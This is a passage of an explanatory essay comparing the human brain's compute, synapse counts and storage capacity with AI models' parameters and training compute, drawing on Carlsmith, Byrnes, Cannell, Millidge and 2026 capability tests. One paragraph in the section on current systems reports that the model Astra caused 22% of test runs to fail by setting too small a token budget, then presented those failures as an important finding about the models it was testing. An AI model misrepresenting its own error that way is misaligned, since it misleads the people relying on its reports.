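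This is a strong argument that human-level AI doesn't have to copy the brain's design, but a much weaker argument that it needs less compute than a brain. Planes are less energy-efficient than birds, and Kokotajlo's hypothetical AI is ten times bigger than a brain. He generally thinks that more size and training make it easier to find a design that works. If he is right, engineers can do without the brain's refinements by using larger systems and more training, and the first successful system might well use more compute than a brain.

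He also uses flight as weak evidence that biology gives a good middle guess. He suspected that an engine's power relative to its weight was key, and then had an assistant collect data on historical engines. Powered flight came at about the time engines matched bird muscle on this measure. He infers that the Wright brothers' skill helped determine who invented the plane, but not the decade in which it was invented. By analogy, human-level AI might arrive within a few years of neural networks as large as the brain, trained for the equivalent of a human lifetime.

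Kokotajlo himself says that one well-chosen example is weak evidence. Nuclear fusion would support the opposite conclusion. Stars show that fusion works, and engineers have long known that temperature and pressure matter, but a fusion power station has proved extremely hard to build. Flight may also be unusually easy to invent, since insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved it separately, while human-level intelligence has evolved once. And although the Wrights didn't need feathers, they did need wings, and they learned from birds. *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* describes how they studied birds, helped to develop simple models of lift to explain how birds fly, and tested those models in wind tunnels.

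### Moravec's retina

Moravec's estimate is a useful test case because he did not try to copy the biology. The retina detects light with about 100 million cells, processes the signals in two further layers, and sends the results to the brain along roughly a million nerve fibres. Part of its job is to detect edges, which computer programs of Moravec's time could also do. Carlsmith reports that Moravec multiplied his figure for the retina by 100,000 to get 1e14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

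The forum post *Parameter vs Synapse?* objects that Moravec compared the retina with the wrong kind of program. People wrote the edge detectors in his comparison by hand, for a task they understood. Modern AI systems learn their own methods, and a learned network can need far more computation than good hand-written code for the same job. The post claims that if one synapse does the work of one parameter, Moravec's figure is too low by more than six orders of magnitude. The largest networks that people could train at the time of the post had about 10 billion parameters, roughly the number of synapses in the retina alone, and they trained them on computers more powerful than the one Moravec thought human-level AI would need.

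The objection is right about the kind of program, but its estimate of six orders of magnitude is too high because it compares the computers people used to train networks with Moravec's figure for running a finished mind. Training takes vastly more compute than running.

Evidence from learned systems is mixed. The networks that predict how retinal cells fire need at least 10,000 times the compute Moravec estimated for the retina, but Carlsmith lists much simpler models that do nearly as well. In one talk, the neuroscientist Markus Meister presented a model with little more than a weighted sum and one further step. Its predictions had a correlation of about 80% with the real response to a film, while the cells' own responses to repeated showings correlated at 85 to 90%. The larger networks may therefore use far more compute than the retina's task requires. Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced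 technologies, compared the computation of the brain with that of learned systems for recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text. He concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is probably enough for the whole brain, which is ten times Moravec's figure. His approach answers the objection about hand-written code, but it relies on a judgement about how much of the brain does comparable work.

Moravec's number is best read as an estimate of the compute that might be enough if programmers understood the rest of the brain as well as they understood edge detection. A forecast about learned systems should allow for the possibility that they need more.

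### Why AI might need as much as a brain, or more

The main reason to expect AI to need more compute than a brain is that a newborn's brain already has learning methods that evolution tested over millions of lifetimes. Byrnes describes a school of thought that AI will remain much less efficient than the brain for a long time, because engineers would have to rediscover what evolution found. Kokotajlo calls the unknown ingredient "special sauce" and considers the amount that AI needs to be the biggest uncertainty in forecasting it. If AI needs about as much special sauce as the brain contains, a brain's worth of compute isn't a useful milestone.

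Byrnes mostly rejects this view. He thinks the tuning that matters is in things like the network's overall layout and the settings that control learning, which a small team could get right by trial and error. He is also unconvinced by the opposite view, that AI will become dramatically more efficient than the brain because evolution is short-sighted. When people propose a better design for intelligence, he usually thinks the brain already uses it or has a better one.

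Human reasoning evolved recently, which is evidence for both sides. It developed quickly, perhaps largely by scaling up a brain like a chimpanzee's, so evolution has had little time to make it efficient, and a better design could probably do the same with fewer resources. But chimpanzees have smaller brains of a similar design and don't do science, so size seems to matter, at least for that design.

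Christiano told Carlsmith he expects that, for at least some tasks, the brain uses most of its resources and works about as efficiently as possible. Carlsmith didn't investigate this. If it is true, a machine that can do everything a brain can needs at least roughly a brain's worth of compute, although a machine that does only science, or only programming, might need less.

The brain may also use a principle that saves several orders of magnitude of computation. If AI researchers don't discover it, they may still reach human level by using bigger computers. Byrnes considers this the most likely way for his own low estimate to be badly wrong. In that case the brain's compute would still be enough in principle, but the machines people actually built would use thousands of times more.

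### How much a single neuron computes

All these comparisons depend on an accurate estimate of the brain's compute. The simplest estimates assume that a neuron just adds up its inputs. But real neurons receive most of their inputs on branches called dendrites, where nearby inputs can strengthen or weaken one another before any signal reaches the cell body.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters by testing how large an artificial network must be to imitate one neuron. They started with that simple kind of neuron, which a network with a single hidden unit (one artificial neuron between the inputs and the output) reproduced almost perfectly. Then they took a detailed simulation of a large cell from a rat's cortex, fed it random inputs, and trained networks to predict from those inputs when the cell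 would fire, to the millisecond.

Many ordinary networks failed. The one that succeeded had seven layers of 128 channels each, or about 900 units. It scored 0.991 at ranking moments when the cell fires above moments when it doesn't, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It also explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. NMDA receptors, which are found at many synapses, caused most of the difficulty. The current they let through depends on the local voltage and lasts for tens of milliseconds, so the effect of one input depends on recent activity at neighbouring synapses. Without these receptors in the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

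Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network needs about 2e10 FLOP/s, about 20,000 times the top of his range for a neuron. For 1e11 neurons, the total is 2e21 FLOP/s, two million times his central estimate for the brain.

If running a brain took 2e21 FLOP/s, 1e15 FLOP/s would no longer be a safe upper bound. But there are several reasons to think 2e21 is too high. It counts every neuron as a large cortical cell, and counting only the 16 billion neurons of the cortex gives about 3e20. Beniaguev and colleagues also expect that a smaller network might suffice, and their network imitated a simulated neuron receiving random input rather than a living cell at work. In 2003, a different group used a network with only two layers to explain 94% of the variation in a detailed model of a similar cell, although the tests differed too much to compare the two results directly.

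There is also a physical objection to the estimate of 2e21 FLOP/s. Anders Sandberg, who has researched brain simulation, calculated from the brain's power consumption of 20 watts that it can perform at most about 2e22 irreversible operations per second. If the brain did the equivalent of 2e21 FLOP/s, it would have only about ten such operations for each FLOP, and a FLOP on a digital computer takes many simpler steps. Carlsmith doesn't consider this kind of limit conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed it.

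He gets a much lower compute estimate from the shape of the cell, using an argument by Dario Amodei, who advised on his report. Dendrites branch like a tree, so they can combine inputs only in groups, and there can't be more groups than inputs. A simple neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 FLOP to add them up and perhaps 10 more for a final non-linear step (something more complicated than adding, such as a threshold), for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are divided among ten branches of 100, each with its own non-linear step, the total rises to only 1,120. Even with one branch per input, the total is only about 11 times that of the simple neuron. The weakness of this argument is that it assumes a fixed amount of compute for each update. If a program has to update every branch each millisecond, while spikes reach each synapse only about once a second, the branches could increase the compute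 needed by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

Needing a large network to predict a neuron doesn't mean that the neuron can do whatever the network can. Carlsmith compares this to a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't be used as one. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing the neuron directly by teaching a single cortical neuron a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that this would succeed. *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, the Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences, leaves the question of which of these abilities the brain actually uses to future work.

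Complicated neurons increase the compute needed to copy a brain. To conclude that human-level AI also needs this extra compute, one would have to show that intelligence depends on what the complications do, and that a computer couldn't do the same thing with less compute than copying them would take.

### Byrnes's estimate of 1e14 FLOP/s

Byrnes bases his figure for a von Neumann-level AI on Carlsmith's multiplication, using low-end values for nearly every factor. He assumes 1e14 synapses that each receive 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, for a total of 1e13 to 1e14 spikes per second. He allows one FLOP for each, partly because he knows of a plausible account on which dendrites contribute little more than simple AND and OR logic. The result is at most 1e14 FLOP per second before any reduction for programming the algorithm directly or leaving out smell, which is why he calls the figure "a very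 conservative upper bound".

The bound applies to mature AI, three years after it becomes widely known how to build such a system, when people have had time to make it efficient. He gives a 75% chance that one RTX 4090 gaming card could then run it at human speed, and an 85% chance that a top gaming PC from 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better. These probabilities are high, but they leave a considerable chance that the upper bound is too low.

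Besides the overlooked principle, he worries about unknown unknowns and about memory. Later in the same post, he argues that the brain stores far less information than its synapse count suggests. If that is wrong, the AI might need 10 to 100 terabytes of memory, which no gaming card has. He gives a low weight to the possibility that researchers will find an algorithm that needs only a small part of what it contains and never notice. He expects someone to remove the useless parts within three years.

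Cannell's criticism is about the hardware. A graphics card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, in which nearly every entry is nonzero. Connections in the cortex are sparse, so a card that represents them as dense blocks has to process at least ten times as many entries, most of them zeros, and it has to do this at every time step, whether or not a spike arrives. At 100 steps per second, he calculates that this takes 1e17 FLOP/s. Separately, he thinks a brain-sized model would need about 100 of these cards to fetch the connection strengths from memory.

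Byrnes replies that a program wouldn't have to store its knowledge the way a brain does. Cannell thinks that storing the knowledge more compactly would require more computation, and Byrnes tested this idea on GPT-3. He guessed that one pass forward and back through the model, about 3e11 FLOP, corresponds to a thought lasting 0.3 seconds. If the whole cortex runs at 1e14 FLOP/s, a tenth of it uses 3e12 FLOP in that time, ten times as much as GPT-3. By Cannell's own count, the two use roughly the same amount. Both results cast doubt on the idea that compact storage requires more computation, though both depend on a loose comparison between a pass through GPT-3 and a human thought.

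The factor of 1,000 between Cannell's 1e17 and Byrnes's 1e14 comes mostly from how well each expects programmers to understand the brain's algorithm. Cannell estimates the compute needed to copy the brain's wiring on a chip poorly suited to it. Byrnes assumes programmers will know the algorithm well enough to arrange it differently.

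## Whether a synapse is comparable to a parameter

Most comparisons between brains and language models are cruder than the arithmetic Cannell and Byrnes disagree about. They compare the number of synapses with the number of parameters and treat one synapse as worth about one parameter. *GPT-175bee*, a joke post on the forum LessWrong, proposes the bee as a unit for this. A honey bee has about a billion synapses in its forebrain, so a model with a billion parameters has a size of one bee. GPT-3 is 175 bees, and the human neocortex, with 140 trillion synapses, is 140,000 bees.

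The table adds a mouse and two newer models, Google's PaLM and Mistral Large 4. The latter is a 2026 model whose developer discloses its size. The last column divides 1e14, the low estimate of synapses in the human brain, by each count.

| System | What is counted | Count | Human synapses for each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honey bee | synapses | about 1e9 | 100,000 |
| Mouse | synapses | 1e11 to 1e12 | 100 to 1,000 |
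| Human | synapses | 1e14 to 3e14 | 1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | parameters | 1.75e11 | 570 |
| PaLM (2022) | parameters | 5.4e11 | 185 |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | all parameters | 1.05e12 | 95 |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | active parameters | 4.9e10 | 2,000 |

The figures in the animal rows are rough. For the bee, *GPT-175bee* multiplies about 140,000 forebrain neurons by 7,000 synapses each, an average for human neurons, to get about a billion. Byrnes also gives a billion in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, but for the whole bee. For the mouse, Beren Millidge, who writes about AI and neuroscience, gives 70 to 100 million neurons. At 1,000 synapses each, that makes about 1e11 synapses, while Cotra used 1e12. Depending on the estimate, GPT-3's parameter count is between a sixth of a mouse's synapse count and nearly twice that count, yet GPT-3 and a mouse have almost no abilities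 in common.

Mistral Large 4 appears twice, once with its total parameters and once with its active parameters, because it sends each token through only part of the network. The active parameters are the ones used for a given token, and their number determines how much arithmetic the token takes. The total is the better match for a synapse count, since what the model has learned is stored across all its parameters. Most of the brain's synapses are also idle at any moment. At Carlsmith's firing rates, between 1% and 10% of them receive a spike in a given tenth of a second, and Mistral Large 4 uses just under 5% of its parameters for each token.

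### Shared parameters

To find vertical edges in an image, a convolutional network, the classic design for images, learns one small filter of perhaps nine parameters, which covers a patch of three by three pixels. It applies the same filter all over the picture, a technique called weight sharing. In a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, it uses those nine parameters about 10,000 times. Without weight sharing, a network would need about 90,000 parameters and would have to learn the same edge detector 10,000 times.

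A brain can't share weights this way, because nothing copies a change in one synapse to similar synapses elsewhere. Byrnes points out that the primary visual cortex consists of many small pieces (he thinks hundreds of thousands), each of which handles a tiny part of the field of view. If they all detect edges, each has to learn to do so independently. For this job, a single parameter may replace 100,000 synapses or more.

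That is a huge discount, but it applies to only part of the brain. Byrnes puts the visual cortex at 18% of the neocortex and says he has no comparably simple explanation for most of the rest. Excluding every visual synapse would still leave more than 80% of the neocortical total, so weight sharing in vision can't account for a hundredfold gap between the brain and a trillion-parameter model.

Language models share parameters across a passage of text. When GPT-3 reads 1,000 tokens at once, it applies the same 175 billion parameters to each of them. An equivalent network with separate connections for every position would need 1.75e14, more than the low estimate for the whole brain. GPT-3 should not be credited with that many synapses, because a person reading the same passage also uses the same synapses for every word, one word after another. Sharing gives the model an advantage in size only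 where a brain has to do the same job in many places at the same time, as in vision.

Cannell tries to correct for sharing by counting the operations a network performs at each step and treating each one as a connection. This raises the size of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, about tenfold. For Deep Speech 2, which transcribes speech, the increase is about 2,500-fold, going by his figures. No single conversion rate would therefore work even for all artificial networks.

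### Storing and computing in the same place

An ordinary computer stores parameters in memory and has to move them to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Cannell, quoted by Byrnes, says that a graphics chip of about 2022 could perform up to 1e15 simple operations per second but fetch only about 1e12 bytes per second from memory. The chip works at full speed only if it uses each number many hundreds of times before fetching the next, so it is very well suited to designs that reuse parameters.

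A synapse both stores a connection strength and applies it, so the value doesn't have to be moved before it is used, but it is available only at that junction. Byrnes suggests that if one piece of knowledge has to take part in 1,000 different calculations, the brain might need 1,000 synapses for it. He offers this as a plausible story, without measurements to support it. If he is right, a synapse count greatly overstates how much a brain has learned, but not how much it computes.

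He also thinks some cortical synapses are innate and serve as a scaffold for the ones that learn. That would lower the number of learned connections by less than a factor of two.

Other considerations make a synapse worth more than a parameter. Millidge notes that a synapse can change on a fast timescale and a slow one at once, while a parameter in a trained model stays fixed. Describing a synapse may take several numbers, such as its strength, how quickly it recovers after a spike and how it responds to different chemicals. A brain also forms and removes connections, and the resulting pattern may store information too, whereas a language model's wiring is regular enough to describe briefly. Neurons have adjustable properties of their own, but Millidge considers these unimportant for the count. Even five extra parameters per neuron would be trivial beside a thousand or more synapses.

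The biggest unknown is how well each system trains its connections. Language models learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how a small change in each parameter would have affected it. The brain probably can't do this directly, because a synapse seems to have access only to what happens near it. *Parameter vs Synapse?* describes a split between people who think the brain does something mysterious and better than backpropagation and people who think it does a clumsy imitation. The post adds that artificial networks built to communicate in spikes perform much worse than ordinary ones, which may mean that a parameter is worth more than a synapse. This is weak evidence, because a poor artificial imitation of spiking neurons may lack whatever makes real ones work. Millidge is also unsure. His first impression is that the brain's method is likely worse, since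 backpropagation is already very efficient, but there has been strong selection pressure to improve the brain's method.

### Large brains and short lives

Even if one synapse did exactly the work of one parameter, a brain and a model of equal ability could have different counts, because a small network can make up for its size by training for longer. One commenter on *GPT-175bee* describes learning as a search through possible circuits, in which a large network can find a good circuit sooner because it searches many at once. Another commenter adds that the network must be large enough at the start to contain a promising circuit for training to improve.

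In his 2024 corrections, Byrnes gives a related reason why spare capacity helps a learner. A large network may use most of its connections to track a vast number of unlikely hypotheses, in case evidence for one of them builds up. After training, an engineer can discard the failed hypotheses and compress the useful part into a much smaller model. This fits the common experience that training a large model and then compressing it works better than training a small one from the start.

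People read much less text than large language models train on. Millidge calculates that someone who read 250 words a minute for 80 years without sleeping would read only about 10 billion tokens. GPT-3 trained on 30 times as many. Under the scaling law that Cotra used, a model with 1e14 parameters needs about 2.7e14 data points. If each data point is one token, that is 27,000 such lifetimes of reading, or about two million years. Under the same law, 10 billion tokens would be the right amount for a model with around 300 million parameters, which is over 300,000 times fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

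Byrnes reports an explanation for this mismatch from the AI researcher Carl Shulman. A brain as big as ours would ideally learn for millions of years, but early humans died long before that. Evolution could enlarge the brain more easily than it could lengthen childhood. If so, much of the brain's size compensates for a lack of experience, and a machine that can read trillions of tokens could manage with far fewer connections.

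Byrnes thinks this is probably part of the explanation but doubts that it is most of it. People who practise a skill tend to reach a plateau, which would be odd if they were short of data, though he admits that other effects of age make this evidence harder to interpret. He also believes the brain's usable memory is much smaller than the argument requires, and he sees no reason for a scaling law fitted to language models to hold for the cortex, which learns differently.

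Millidge suggests that either data limits human intelligence and the brain has grown enormous to compensate, or the brain learns more from each piece of data. He leans towards the second, with some of the first mixed in. People choose what to look at and what to try, so their data is probably better than random text from the internet. Evolution would also have put great pressure on the brain to learn efficiently, whereas AI developers have until recently worried mostly about compute. His most interesting argument is that a small monkey probably receives about as much visual and auditory input as a person, yet evolution kept enlarging the cortical areas that process it. If the shortage of data were so severe that extra neurons brought almost no benefit, natural selection would hardly have favoured them.

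He also says that people learn many tasks from fewer examples than AI systems do. Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, has objected to such comparisons because they often compare a student who has years of prior learning with a network that starts with none. A pretrained language model is a fairer comparison.

Everyone in this dispute also has to decide what counts as data, and the answer changes the result completely. Words are a tiny part of what a person takes in. Cannell estimates that the optic nerves deliver about 1e7 bits per second, which adds up to 1e16 bits by the age of 30, ten times his estimate of what the synapses can store. On that count the brain isn't short of experience at all. Much of the visual stream repeats itself, though, since a room looks nearly the same from one moment to the next. (Millidge's own total for vision is too low. He gives 2.5 billion images for 80 years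 at 60 frames per second, but 2.5 billion is the number of seconds. The number of frames is about 150 billion.)

The trade-off between size and experience is a good reason to expect a machine with plenty of data to need fewer connections than a brain. We can't use it to calculate how many fewer, because the scaling laws come from one kind of learner and it's unclear whether humans learn from very little data or plenty.

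### Comparing total training compute

Cannell would compare total training compute instead of synapse and parameter counts. He calculates it by multiplying the computation a network does per second by the time it spends learning, and he expects it to predict how capable the network becomes. A large brain that learns for 30 years and a smaller model that trains on a vast amount of text can have similar totals.

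He starts with the human brain's 2e14 synapses, each receiving about one spike per second, and rounds this to 1e14 events per second. He multiplies this by 100 because a graphics chip would also have to process the silent connections. Over a billion seconds, this comes to 1e25 operations. His figures for the others are 1e17 for a honey bee, 2e22 for a raven and 3e23 for GPT-3.

The method can explain some cases that a simple count cannot. The long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice as many as a human, but it matures faster, so its brain gets less training before adulthood. Cannell adds that the open ocean offers little opportunity to learn about tools.

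Cannell's own table also includes the computers that secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which learned nothing even though they performed the equivalent of about 5e28 FLOP between 2018 and 2022, 5,000 times his human figure. He applies his rule only to systems with flexible and efficient learning methods. That condition is reasonable, but whether AI systems meet it is a large part of what a forecaster wants to find out. He also had to rank the systems by judgement. He placed a program that plays the game Minecraft between a cat and a raven, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that.

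By this measure, the largest AI systems have already overtaken the human brain. If training compute grew 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's level, as in the data that Crox used, it passed the brain's total of 1e25 FLOP in about 2023 and reached nearly 2e26 in 2025. Cannell had predicted AI about as capable as people between 2026 and 2032, and he treated his estimate of the brain's total as uncertain by roughly a factor of ten. A system with 20 times that total that still falls short of people would count against the simplest version of his model but would not refute it. He always allowed that some new algorithms might be necessary.

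A related puzzle is the mismatch, mentioned earlier, between the engineer's and AI's ratios of training compute to running compute. According to Byrnes, the engineer's ratio is about 20, some seven orders of magnitude below Karnofsky's several hundred million for AI.

A short calculation makes the gap less mysterious. Running a language model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a third of the 6 that training takes. For a model that works at one token per second, or 3.15e7 tokens a year, the ratio is therefore:

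training compute ÷ one year's running compute = 3 × (training tokens) ÷ (3.15e7)

The number of parameters cancels out of the ratio. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens give a ratio of about 29,000, and 10 trillion tokens would give about a million. Karnofsky's higher figure fits the models Cotra expected, which need much more training. Cotra's short-horizon median implies a ratio of about 30 million, and her medium-horizon median implies about 100 billion. For the engineer, the ratio is the number of years in her upbringing.

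So in each case the ratio mostly measures how much experience the learner needs relative to how fast it works. Whatever explains why people learn from so little data would also explain most of the seven orders of magnitude.

The difference greatly affects how much compute AI needs. If a machine could run on 1e14 FLOP/s and learn in 20 years of running, its training would take about 6e22 FLOP, a fifth of what GPT-3 took. Byrnes concludes that anyone with hardware good enough to run such a system could also train one from scratch. No existing language model learns nearly that efficiently.

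### What people conclude from the counts

Geoffrey Hinton used connection counts to argue that AI may already learn better than people. He told CBS News that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots knew far more than any person. He inferred that they have "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

The observation is hard to dispute if knowledge means facts that people have written down. The inference is weaker, because the chatbot was trained on far more text than a person reads. A learner with a worse method and 30 or more times as much text could easily end up with more facts. A person's 100 trillion synapses also support seeing, walking, recognising faces and keeping the body alive, which the chatbot doesn't do. Hinton's comparison does show that very broad knowledge of the written world doesn't require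 100 trillion connections.

A commenter on *GPT-175bee* held a more careful version of the same view. Having seen what current models could do, the commenter concluded that they get one or two orders of magnitude more out of a parameter than a brain gets out of a synapse, "at least when you train them for ridiculously long". Another commenter thought that GPT-3 already matched or exceeded people at the specific thing it does, but that human brains also do other things. These qualifications leave open how many parameters a system would need to do those other things, or to learn from the amount of data a human gets.

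Millidge tried to compare language models with the brain's language areas alone. He assumed that each cortical neuron has about 1,000 synapses, which gives 16 trillion for the whole cortex and 10 to 30 trillion for the brain. He estimated that Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the two regions best known for language, take up about 6% of the cortex and have 400 to 700 billion synapses. PaLM had 540 billion parameters. Since language models of that size seemed to him roughly human-level at language, he concluded that a parameter and a synapse are equivalent to within an order of magnitude.

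The agreement depends on a low synapse count. The tissue samples described earlier put the neocortex at about 1.5e14 synapses, or more than 9,000 per neuron, and 6% of that is 9 trillion. (Even with Millidge's own assumptions, 6% of 16 trillion is nearly a trillion, somewhat more than he gives.) On the higher count, the language areas have about 17 times as many synapses as PaLM had parameters and 9 times as many as Mistral Large 4 has. If the models are as capable as those areas, a parameter is equivalent to about ten synapses, which agrees with the *GPT-175bee* commenter. But human language also draws on memory, perception and planning elsewhere in the brain, so the right share of the cortex could be much bigger than 6%.

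His comparisons for the other senses show larger gaps. He estimates that the auditory cortex has 700 billion to 1 trillion synapses, but Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, comes close to human accuracy with 1.2 billion parameters. For vision he estimates 3 to 5 trillion synapses, against about 900 million parameters for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Millidge isn't sure whether the models are more efficient or the brain solves a harder problem. The second explanation must account for some of the gap, because the auditory cortex also has to locate sounds, follow music and pick one voice out of a crowd, while Whisper only has to turn speech into text.

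Other people read the same gap as a sign that models are still too small. One reply to the forum question *Is it a coincidence that GPT-3 requires roughly the same amount of compute as is necessary to emulate the human brain?* compares running compute. GPT-3 takes about 1e12 FLOP per token, and a person writes at about one token per second, while the brain does perhaps 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP of useful work in that time. That puts the brain two to three orders of magnitude ahead. The writer thinks it natural that human-like abilities began to appear as models approached human levels of compute, and expects the trend to continue as they get closer. (The reply assumes 4 FLOP per parameter. With the usual figure of 2, the gap doubles.)

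This view explains why bigger models have tended to be better, but so does the view that a trillion parameters are nearly enough. The two views differ on what a trillion-parameter model will still be unable to do after the best possible training. Mistral Large 4 is a problem for anyone who uses running compute to compare models with the brain. It has 49 billion active parameters and does less than a third of the arithmetic per token that GPT-3 did in 2020, so by this measure it is further from the brain than GPT-3.

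### What current systems can and cannot do

The best AI systems of 2026 are clearly better than people in some respects and worse in others. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model of that name can fill in forms, analyse scientific data, and build and test websites. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. OpenAI's account of its own product isn't independent evidence, but outside tests also show that these systems can do a great deal.

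Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models the kind of work that Epoch AI's staff do every week and graded it by the standards they would apply to an employee. They tested six models on 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to the newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The two highest-scoring models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI.

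The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that require judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set too small a token budget for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to learn from but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. It did well enough at basic charts that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

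Epoch AI published another round of tests on 17 November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the newer versions of both models and four others, and none met the employee standard.

AI agents also fall short on freelance work, but they are improving fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as a paid professional did. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared, and that Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%.

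OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose how large these models are, so we can't conclude from these failures that the models need more parameters, or from their successes that a trillion is enough. Fable 5.2's results would mean something quite different if it had ten trillion parameters rather than one trillion, and outsiders don't know how many it has.

Models also differ in more than size. The newer Remote Labor Index results used better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task, so some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% may come from the scaffolding rather than the model. Rankings also vary by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a record 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's capabilities index, but only 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Differences in training are a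 more natural explanation for why each model leads in a different subject than a difference in parameter count alone.

Open-weight models are better evidence because their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can count them. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best of them scores about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models did six or seven months earlier. That level of cybersecurity skill therefore requires no more parameters than the open model has, even if the closed models were larger. The same reasoning would apply to Epoch's office tasks once a model of known size completed them. A failure would be weaker evidence, because a model of the same size might succeed with better training.

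## How much information the brain's synapses store

If a lifetime of experience uses only a small part of what the brain's synapses could hold, a machine with far fewer than 100 trillion parameters could know as much as a person. Checking this requires estimating how much information the synapses could hold and how much a person has stored.

The unit for both is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when the two answers are equally likely. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three bits. A byte is eight bits, so a gigabyte is 8e9 bits.

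A model's storage capacity can far exceed the information it learns from training. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes gives the example of a model with 1e11 parameters that trains on a single token. At a realistic 2 bits per parameter, the model can store 25 gigabytes, but the token carries only 11 bits if it comes from a vocabulary of 2,048 equally likely tokens. Byrnes added the example in June 2024 because he had been sloppy about this distinction in the original post.

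### Bits per synapse

A synapse with two possible strengths can hold one bit, and one with 16 reliably distinguishable strengths can hold four bits. A synapse's strength is closely related to the size of its spine, the small knob on the receiving cell's dendrite where the synapse sits. Researchers can therefore estimate the number of distinguishable strengths from how precisely the brain sets spine sizes.

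The ideal experiment would give two synapses the same history and see how similar they become. Brains sometimes do this unprompted, when one axon (a neuron's outgoing fibre) connects twice to the same dendrite. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, looked for such pairs in electron-microscope images of the hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories, from three adult rats. In the 17 pairs they analysed, the two spines were nearly identical in volume, with a typical standard deviation of 8.3% of the pair's average. Across all the spines, the largest had 60 times the volume of the smallest. They then calculated how many sizes fit into that range:

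number of sizes = log(60) ÷ log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

The value 1.015 sets the spacing between synapse sizes so that an ideal observer could tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time. This gives 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits per synapse. A stricter standard of 76% gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the main set of spines by sorting them into non-overlapping bins. They found 24 sizes and between 4.1 and 4.59 bits per synapse. This supports the earlier arithmetic but provides little evidence about other synapses, because the analysis used the same spines.

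Estimates from other data are lower. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine across mammalian brains. It gives 2.7 to 2.8 bits for spine volume in the rat hippocampus and attributes the difference from earlier results to the method of estimation. The amount of information a synapse can store may also change with experience. *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* reports that this amount increased in the rat hippocampus after electrical stimulation that strengthens synapses.

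The brain can't set or read such fine differences quickly, because many spikes fail to release any transmitter. Bartol and colleagues calculate that a synapse with a 10% chance of release has to average over about 1,300 spikes to reach the precision they observed. That takes nearly 22 minutes at one spike per second, and more than three and a half hours at one spike every ten seconds, the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

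Spine size may also miss a large part of the capacity, because the choice of which cells a synapse connects also stores information. If an axon could reach any of the 16 billion neurons in the cortex, specifying one would take 34 bits, seven times the 4.7 bits for strength. Real axons can reach far fewer cells, and specifying one of 1,000 would take 10 bits.

*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that calculations of this kind give only upper bounds, because they assume an observer who can inspect every synapse directly, while a brain has to recover its memories through the firing of neurons. Memories also interfere with one another. In networks whose synapses have a limited number of strengths, new memories automatically overwrite old ones (Barrett and van Rossum, 2008, *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*). Multiplying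 the bits per synapse by the number of synapses ignores both problems. A better method may not be available soon. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) says that no framework existed for measuring the information in a network's connections, and develops one for a simple kind of memory network.

### Bits per parameter

Language models are easier to study, because researchers can control exactly what a model sees. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and trained models on their biographies. Each person had a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major and an employer, all drawn at random from fixed lists. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, which is 16 bits, and an employer was one of 263, which is 8. The five facts together come to about 47 bits. (The biographies also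 named the city where the person worked, but that followed from the employer and added nothing.)

The models stored about 2 bits per parameter once they had seen each fact 1,000 times in varied wording. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could store the facts on roughly 40 million of these people. With only 100 exposures per fact, the rate fell to 1 bit. The models could also use the stored facts, for example to answer a question about somebody's birthday without reciting the biography.

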